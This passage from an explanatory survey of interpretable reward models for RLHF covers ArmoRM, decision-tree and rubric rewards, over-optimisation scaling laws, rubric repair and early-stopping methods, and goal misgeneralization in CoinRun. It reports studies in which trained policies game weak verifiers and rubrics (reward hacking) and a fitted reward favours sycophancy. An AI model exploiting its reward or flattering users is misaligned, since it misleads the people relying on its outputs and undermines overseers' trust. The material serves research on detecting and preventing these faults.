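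They considered fixed weights too rigid because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but hardly matters in a maths problem. In ArmoRM, a second, much smaller network reads the prompt and sets the 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to one. This network learned from ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the response, and a rule without negative weights cannot subtract points for length. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected each score $s_i$ before weighting it:

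$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda_i\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average, but a score could still favour long answers to one type of prompt and short answers to another.

For any one response, an engineer can see all 19 scores and all 19 weights. Wang and colleagues give the example of a high score that owes 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length, a fault that would be obvious from the breakdown. But the network that sets the weights is as unreadable as the one that produces the scores. There is no fixed list of weights for someone to approve before training, so a careful reader would have to inspect the weights for many different prompts. (ArmoRM is also one of the two models that Nadaf examined with post hoc tools.)

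ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6. ArmoRM also learned from many more datasets, so the difference does not isolate the effect of named scores.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, raised other objections to ArmoRM: some of its 19 qualities overlap, the ratings for different qualities come from different datasets, and nobody had checked how accurately it predicts each one. Their model is a concept bottleneck, so all information about the response must pass through a small set of named concepts. They used ten concepts, and GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better on each. As in ArmoRM, a network sets the weights for each prompt.

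Collecting ten labels for every comparison is expensive, so their program requests only the labels that should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, it might request a label for which of two responses is more truthful but not for which is easier to read. This improved the concept scores faster than choosing labels at random, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. A reward model's overall accuracy therefore does not show whether its scores measure the concepts they are named after.

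### A decision tree over five scores

Min Li replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree in a January 2025 post for the RLHFlow project. The tree compares two responses using the differences between their ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It applies at most three tests to each pair, so it has at most eight leaves. Each leaf gives the probability that the first response is better.

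Li first used such trees to describe how different judges choose between responses. The data came from HelpSteer2, where people rated responses from 0 to 4 on the five qualities and said which response in each pair they preferred. Li showed 2,448 of these pairs to 34 language models and fitted a separate tree to each judge's choices. Li showed each model every pair in both orders and discarded answers that changed with the order. Thirteen models gave consistent answers less than half the time.

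The tree for human choices tested helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, and the tree for GPT-4o had nearly the same structure. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, tested verbosity first. A developer planning to label comparisons with that model could see from its tree that it would favour long answers.

The human tree is less informative than it looks. In HelpSteer2, "helpfulness" means how helpful a response is overall. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.90 between people's preferences and the difference in helpfulness ratings. A tree that tests helpfulness first therefore does little more than restate that people prefer the response they consider better, without showing what makes it helpful.

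Li then built a reward model with the same design, starting from a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had developed that model using 80,000 comparisons. Li retrained only its last layer to predict the five ratings, then fitted a tree to human preferences using the differences between predicted ratings. The first tests in this tree are for differences in helpfulness as small as 0.03.

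Because the tree judges pairs, it does not give a single response a reward as the trees for aircraft did for a single step. Someone training a language model on it would need another step, such as comparing every response with the same reference answer. Rules of this kind can also produce circular preferences. Take a tree that prefers the more helpful response if the gap exceeds 0.03 and otherwise prefers the more correct one:

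| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.4 |
| B | 3.02 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.04 | 3.0 |

A beats B and B beats C on correctness, but C beats A on helpfulness. Li tested the tree on a benchmark and did not report training a language model with it.

### How much did the tree contribute?

Li's model scored 95.4 on RewardBench in January 2025, the highest score at the time. The Skywork model it started from scored 94.3. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so the gain corresponds to roughly 30 of them.

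Li's model added both a tree and training on HelpSteer2's ratings and human preferences, which are good training data even without a tree. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used them to train ordinary neural reward models based on a different 70-billion-parameter network, and their best versions scored 93.7 and 94.1. The Skywork model may already have been trained on some of this data, since PromptLayer's *Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2* lists HelpSteer2 among the model's training sources.

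The closest comparison is Dorka's model from *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. It builds on the same Skywork model and predicts the same five ratings, but a neural network combines them, as in ArmoRM. It scored 94.4, so predicting the ratings apparently added little by itself. Dorka trained the combining network on Skywork's comparisons, while Li fitted the tree to the human preferences in HelpSteer2, so the remaining one-point difference could come from the tree, the human preferences or both.

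Separating these explanations would require fitting a neural network and a tree to the same predicted ratings and human preferences, which Li's post does not do. The results do suggest that a tree with eight leaves can combine five scores without losing accuracy, which is unsurprising when one score nearly determines the answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a network trained to predict helpfulness alone scored 93.0, against 92.4 for one trained on all five ratings. The other four ratings may help readers more than they improve the model's accuracy.

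RewardBench had become too easy to separate the leading models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a harder test, built mostly on new prompts from real users. In most of its tasks the reward model has to pick the correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
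|---|---|---|
| Skywork model | 94.3 | 75.3 |
| Dorka's network over five ratings | 94.4 | 76.7 |
| Li's tree over five ratings | 95.4 | Not among the leading models listed |

Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions agreed less for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. This may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

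As with the simulated robots, an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their new benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with how useful a reward model was for picking the best of 16 finished responses. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results poorly, because some high-scoring reward models barely helped, particularly those built on a different network from the policy's.

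### Features that get their names afterwards

ArmoRM and Li's tree both require someone to choose the qualities in advance and pay for ratings. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided this by using a sparse autoencoder to find the features. They trained it on a language model's internal state, taken halfway through the layers, as the model processed 50 million passages of general text. They then froze the autoencoder and used ordinary comparisons to learn one weight per feature. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features, with the same weights for every prompt.

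After training, GPT-4o named the features by looking at passages that activated them. The feature "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877, and "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.000801. The signs look sensible, but the names fit loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. If the feature responds to such lines, part of its positive weight rewards a polite formula unrelated to ethics.

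The sum is also long. The largest version has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which are active for any one response. An engineer can look up the largest terms but could hardly read the whole reward, as they could if it had only three weights or were a tree with eight leaves.

Changing a weight did have a targeted effect. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses, scores for safe answers to risky prompts went up and other scores barely moved. Their model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM. The score fell to 68.4 when they replaced the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size and trained that instead, so the learned features improved accuracy as well as making the reward easier to inspect.

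### From a constitution to 89 weights

A name such as "correctness" doesn't fully define a criterion. A rubric describes each criterion in writing, with a scale and scoring instructions, and a language model called a verifier applies it. People can read what the verifier is told to look for, but not how it reaches a score.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, carried this approach furthest. They began with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, and turned it into a reward in six steps:

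1. Claude Opus 4.7 converted the constitution into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scale, a source passage and notes for the verifier. About 60% concern avoiding harm or being helpful.
2. The researchers kept 89 items for their experiments. These were the items whose scores varied enough to be informative, along with all the items whose weights they planned to change.
3. They assembled several candidate responses to each prompt, most of which a language model had written to differ in a particular way. When a user asked for feedback on a poem, for example, there was one candidate for each rating from 1 to 5.
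4. The model they were about to train acted as the verifier and scored each candidate on all 89 items.
5. The same model read the whole constitution and ranked the candidates from best to worst.
6. A program fitted one weight per item, so that the weighted sums predicted the rankings as well as possible.

The last step uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, called the Plackett-Luce model. The probability that a candidate comes first is:

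$$P(y \text{ comes first}) = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{R(y')}}$$

Here $R(y)$ is a candidate's weighted sum, and the denominator sums over all the candidates for that prompt. After removing the top-ranked candidate, the program applies the same formula to the others to predict which comes second, and so on. With only two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The researchers rewrote items repeatedly so that a higher score always meant more of a single behaviour. They split an early item on political balance into two, one for how fully a response develops liberal arguments and one for how fully it develops conservative arguments, because a single scale could not distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

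Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) has to be scored differently, because praise for a poem may be sincere. The verifier removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response and checks how much the original judgement differs from the new one. For the discrimination item, the verifier does the same with details such as gender.

Gaebler and colleagues repeated the process for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. They fitted each model's weights to about 800 rankings. The model itself ranked the responses, so the weights reflect its own reading of the constitution. The method would work equally well with human rankings.

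As a check, they compared the fitted rewards with five neural reward models. On potentially harmful requests, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower on other subjects.

### Changing political lean and helpfulness

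The main experiments tested whether changing a few weights would change the corresponding behaviour of a trained model. For political lean, Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount:

$$R' = R + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma\,(s_{\text{conservative}} - s_{\text{liberal}})$$

Here $R$ is the fitted reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the candidates, and each $s$ is a response's score on one item. If $\beta$ is 1 and a response scores two points higher for conservative arguments than for liberal ones, its reward rises by one standard deviation. A negative $\beta$ favours liberal arguments.

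For each training prompt, they selected the candidate response with the highest modified reward, then trained the model to imitate the selected responses. The candidates stayed the same throughout, and only the weights changed.

They tested the trained models on political questions, using another language model to judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more. As $\beta$ increased, all three models gave more conservative answers. The change carried over to seven topics left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen could be moved in both directions at least as far as the most liberal and most conservative existing models tested for comparison.

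To increase helpfulness, they raised the weights on four items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult, and left every item about harm unchanged. They tested the models on requests where the more helpful of two answers had also been the less safe one. The higher weights made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on types of harmful request left out of training. The weights let a developer choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but they did not remove the trade-off.

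The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, most clearly the versions of Gemma that the researchers had pushed strongly towards conservative answers. General knowledge and the ability to follow instructions stayed broadly stable across the settings, though some trained models did worse than the originals. The researchers trained each version only once, so their margins of error do not include the variation between training runs.

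### A reward for sycophancy, found and reversed

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward for Gemma gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma received the constitution before ranking the candidates, but its rankings still tended to favour responses that deferred to the user's opinion.

This fault was visible in the list of weights before anyone trained a model on the reward. With an ordinary neural reward model, someone would have had to suspect sycophancy and design a test for it. The sign of one weight among 89 needs careful interpretation, though. When several items measure overlapping behaviour, the fitting program may give one a positive weight because another has a large negative one.

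Gaebler and colleagues reversed the incentive by penalizing both sycophancy and the opposite fault, disagreeing with users just to appear independent. They then asked the trained models to rate pieces of writing from 1 to 5, once after the user claimed to like the piece and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Since the writing was identical, any difference in the ratings came from the user's stated opinion.

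A stronger penalty made the difference much smaller in all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. At the strongest penalties, it was smaller than in any existing model tested for comparison. Some difference remained, partly because the verifier sometimes gave sycophantic responses too low a sycophancy score.

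A developer can also rule out such incentives from the start. In a second version of the reward, the researchers allowed only positive or zero weights for desirable behaviours and only negative or zero weights for undesirable ones. The rankings could then determine how much each behaviour mattered but not whether it was good or bad. The results were similar to those of the first version.

### Biased labels

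A limited set of criteria may also prevent a reward model from learning a bias in its labels. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model recommends one of two occupations. Women hold at least 90% of the jobs in one and at most 10% in the other. Each description of a person appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, with nothing else changed.

The researchers then corrupted the preferences by reversing each one that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100% across runs. They fitted rubric rewards and five neural reward models to the corrupted data and used each one to select responses for training.

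Models trained with the neural rewards recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the corruption increased. They also became more likely to recommend films by gender, although the corrupted data contained nothing about films. Models trained with the rubric rewards changed little on either task, even when the researchers put no limits on the signs of the weights.

The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but no item for which gender benefits. A weight on that item can encourage or discourage unequal treatment in general, but it can't favour the stereotypical job for a woman over the unstereotypical one unless another item is correlated with that choice.

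The comparison was not quite even. The neural models were further trained only on 400 preferences about jobs, all subject to corruption. The rubric rewards learned from 200 such preferences and about 600 uncorrupted rankings on other subjects, which may have diluted the bias. A fairer test would train both kinds of reward model on the same mixture.

### Missing criteria and fixed candidates

The limit that kept out the gender bias can also exclude good reasons for a preference, as a missing feature can in a reward tree. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a rubric gives no direct control over behaviours it omits, and that training may accidentally encourage such a behaviour if it tends to accompany something the rubric rewards. The experiments left out 240 of the 329 items, so the rubric covered fewer behaviours, although the omitted items rarely distinguished between the candidates.

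They tested only a few of the 89 weights in use. Political arguments are fairly easy to recognise and separate from other behaviour. Items such as honesty and respect for human oversight may overlap more, and changing one of their weights could have wider effects.

The training method also gave the model less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. The model imitated the best of a few prepared responses and never searched for new ones that would score higher. Reinforcement learning would search for them, and could find responses that the verifier scored well by mistake. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether a model trained that way would learn to game the rubric.

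## What happens when an agent optimises the reward hard

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own responses, and training reinforces the ones that score highest. Over thousands of steps, the language model can move towards responses unlike any that people compared, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Training tends to find responses that the reward model scores too high, because the language model learns to produce more of these and to avoid those scored too low.

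Over-optimisation means training so hard on a learned reward that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The robot arm that learned to spin instead of reaching its target is one example. The same problem occurs when language models are trained on written criteria that anyone can read.

### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

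The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues described the true score $R$ with two formulas, one for picking the best of $n$ responses and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Both constants take different values in the two formulas. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 in the best-of-$n$ formula, the true score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when $d$ is 5. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly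 predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random errors alone would not necessarily cause a decline in the true score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of learned score then brings half a point of true score on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the learned score but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise must have a different distribution or the decline must have another cause, such as behaviour for which the reward model no longer tracks quality.

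Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early and did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings.

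The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods.

More recent work measures how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

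$$\text{improvement} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the original model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, and therefore the useful divergence, but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

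### Why a low error rate guarantees little

A small example shows how an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy, as happened with the simulated robots. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, and people have made 1,000 comparisons:

| Manoeuvre | Comparisons it appears in | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with plenty of room | 1,000 | 2.2 | About 2.2 |
| Pass closely | 999 | 0 | 0 |
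| Drive on the pavement | 1 | 0 | The highest value allowed |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person has a 10% chance of mistakenly preferring the pavement to the wide pass. If that happens in the only comparison involving the pavement, the fitting program gives the pavement the highest reward it can. New comparisons drawn in the same way would almost never include the pavement, so the reward model would look excellent when tested on them, but an agent trained on it would drive on the pavement every time.

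More comparisons of wide and close passes would not help, however many were added. The mistake would still have a 10% chance of happening and would still lose 2.2 points, so the expected loss would stay at 0.22 points.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the usual fitting method can lead to an expected loss of at least 0.1, whatever the number of comparisons. They showed this by constructing a problem with four actions.

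They also proved that a guarantee returns under two conditions:

- The comparisons cover the good behaviour well. They need not cover every kind of bad behaviour.
- The agent trains on a pessimistic reward, which scores each behaviour near the bottom of the range that the data allow.

The expected loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In the example, one comparison leaves the pavement's reward very uncertain, so its pessimistic score is low and the car passes with plenty of room. Penalising uncertainty is the opposite of Bewley and Lecue's upper confidence bound, which favoured uncertain recordings so that a person would check them, but there may be nobody checking during training.

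The guarantee assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A reward tree with fixed tests has that form, because its return is a weighted sum of the number of steps spent in each leaf. But the program chooses the tests from the same data, so the proof does not cover the whole procedure. A person reading a tree can still apply the idea by lowering the reward of any leaf that is based on very few steps, like the single-step leaf in the aircraft experiments. Zhu and colleagues had no equally strong result for neural networks, but they saw their analysis as a reason to keep the policy close to the original model.

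*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Its upper bound on the reward model's error under the new policy depends on the error on the training data and on an amplification factor, which grows as the policy moves towards responses that were rare in those data. The bound no longer applies if the policy produces responses that could never have appeared in the data.

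None of these results depends on whether people can read the reward. Making the reward readable could help only if it reduced the reward's errors, or if someone noticed the errors and acted on them.

### Testing a readable reward under pressure

Rubrics provide the best test so far, because developers now use them widely in reinforcement learning and people can read every criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. A verifier decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was:

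$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion applies to the response and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns those points by avoiding the faults. If a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

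The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both against a panel of three leading models from different companies; none of the three was used in training. On medical responses from the original model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated an exploitation rate:

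$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the new medical credits were wrong. This is a conservative estimate, because a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine.

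This was hard to predict from the weak verifier's performance before training, when it wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria on the original model's responses. That figure is not directly comparable with the exploitation rate, which covers only new credits, but it shows that a verifier can be accurate on average and still be easy to exploit during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

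Because the reward consisted of separate criteria, the researchers could look at exactly where each of 53,447 wrong credits arose. They used a language model to describe the errors and sorted them into three groups of similar size:

- The response met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose but not the daily maximum.
- The verifier treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out.
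- The response mentioned the right topic but did not make the required point.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same. Choosing a better verifier therefore reduced the number of errors without eliminating any kind.

### When the verifier is right and the rubric is wrong

A verifier that applied every criterion in a rubric perfectly would still reward bad responses if the rubric left something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel models to compare medical responses from the original model with responses from the model trained with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

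The judges also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. After training, the model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its responses were longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of features such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than every way it might mislead. The evidence is only correlational, since the researchers did not change this balance and retrain the model. They also ran each training set-up only once and used no human judges in the comparison.

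Another explanation, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is that adding up points across criteria causes much of the damage. Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn one point each for telling the user to call an ambulance, to rest and to loosen tight clothing. An answer that leaves out only the ambulance still earns two-thirds of the reward. It would earn nothing if the reward required meeting all three criteria.

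The study trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the usual kind of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

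The researchers then changed one thing at a time and retrained the model:

| Change to the training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None: add up the criteria | 26.0 |
| Make the answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Change the weights | 25.3 |
| Group the same criteria, so that each group counts only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 |
| Give one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Rewrite the groups and add conditions that cancel their credit | 36.8 |
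| Original model, for comparison | 54.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so adding them up was part of the problem. But even the best version in the table stayed far below the original model, so Mahmoud and colleagues may also be right that the rubrics omit important faults. When the criteria were added up, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose in writing.

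A decision tree can avoid some of this compensation. If it first checks whether the answer gives the urgent advice, an answer that doesn't goes to a low-scoring branch, where its other good features need not make up for the omission. Li's tree, which uses five quality scores, could work this way, but it has been tested only on a benchmark.

### Finding a fault is not the same as preventing it

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows how much a developer can learn before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. The reward therefore favoured an answer that dropped the key advice and mentioned one more item.

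Separate scores also help during training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fell consistently while the total rose, which someone watching only the total would miss. They instead compare responses on each part separately, so that a large gain on one part cannot hide a loss on another, and they report more stable improvement.

Readable parts can even help with a model already trained on an unreadable reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared responses from before and after training and fitted a new reward model that explained the difference. They used a sparse autoencoder to split this reward into features and looked for features that were unusually active in known examples of cheating. These features identified cheating responses with over 90% precision, and penalising the features reduced the cheating.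 Someone has to notice each kind of cheating first, because the method needs examples of it.

All these tools show a person where a reward is weak, but the agent still gains just as much by exploiting it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the policy exploited criteria that anyone could have read. A readable reward helps only if someone finds the fault and changes the reward, the verifier or the length of training.

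Some faults also can't be seen in a rubric's text because they come from the verifier's own biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such biases by giving a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. A model trained on medical prompts with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

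### Repairing the rubric before training

People can look for flaws in a readable rubric before an agent exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with language models. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia received full marks. The revised rubric also checked the city's location.

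After up to seven rounds of repair, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, versus 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria. Models trained on them scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons. The advantage remained after adjusting for length and formatting, which suggests less gaming, but the study did not measure this directly.

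*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rubrics on requests that nobody could honestly fulfil, where a good answer has to admit that the evidence is missing or contradictory. On 45 tasks selected to be difficult, even the best rubric generator failed 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed, but preparing that list meant working out in advance what an honest answer could say, which is harder for ordinary prompts.

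### Changing the reward during training, or stopping

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on satisfying the same criterion every time. It scores all responses to a prompt in that step on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. The method needs no extra calls to the verifier.

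The table shows the scores a stronger judge gave an eight-billion-parameter model on tests that differ from the training prompts. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Score from the stronger judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout, best point | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Without dropout, late average | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| With about half the criteria dropped, best point | 31.5% | 69.8% |
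| With about half the criteria dropped, late average | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have scored ten points higher than continuing with dropout. But the training verifier's score kept rising after the peak, so it could not show when to stop. The stronger judge could, but it cost about 20 times as much per word, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks.

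Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. At intervals, they gave the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning to satisfy the rubric, and stops shrinking when real progress ends. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak verifier, the training reward gave no such signal, so a developer relying on it would have trained to the end. Stopping early can only preserve the improvement made so far.

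When a reward model is learned from comparisons, developers can also refit it as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write. This significantly improved results in summarising and chatbot tasks without new labels. Reweighting can't help much when the policy starts writing something that none of the old comparisons contained.

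Only new labels can fill that gap, but their effect on over-optimisation in language models seems largely unmeasured. The evidence comes mainly from small control tasks, where agents went wrong when people stopped labelling too early. Some theory also supports new labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed reward and corrects it with comparisons collected along the way. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

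Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about the pairs whose differences the existing comparisons cover least. In the cyclist example, people would next compare the pavement with the wide pass, and a few more answers would probably be enough to keep the car on the road. For language models, a useful experiment would compare collecting all the human labels at the start with collecting the same number throughout training. People who do not see the rubric would judge the results.

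## Whether the trained agent adopts the goal in its reward

An agent may score well on a correct reward that people have read and approved, yet still pursue a different goal. Reading the reward more carefully won't reveal this, because the fault is in the agent. In the CartPole example, the fault was in the tree itself, which had no rule for the cart's position, so a reader could find it.

### What training does with the reward

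Many algorithms train a policy by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more probable. In the simplest version, each update is:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy chooses the actions in trajectory $\tau$. The gradient is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes those actions more probable. The return $G$ and the step size $\eta$ determine how far to move in that direction.

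The return only scales the update, so the update contains no information about why the trajectory scored well. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same returns, and training cannot distinguish between them. After training, the developer can delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is ten points for reaching the coin, which a reward tree would represent as one test with two leaves.

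During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the full ten points in every training level.

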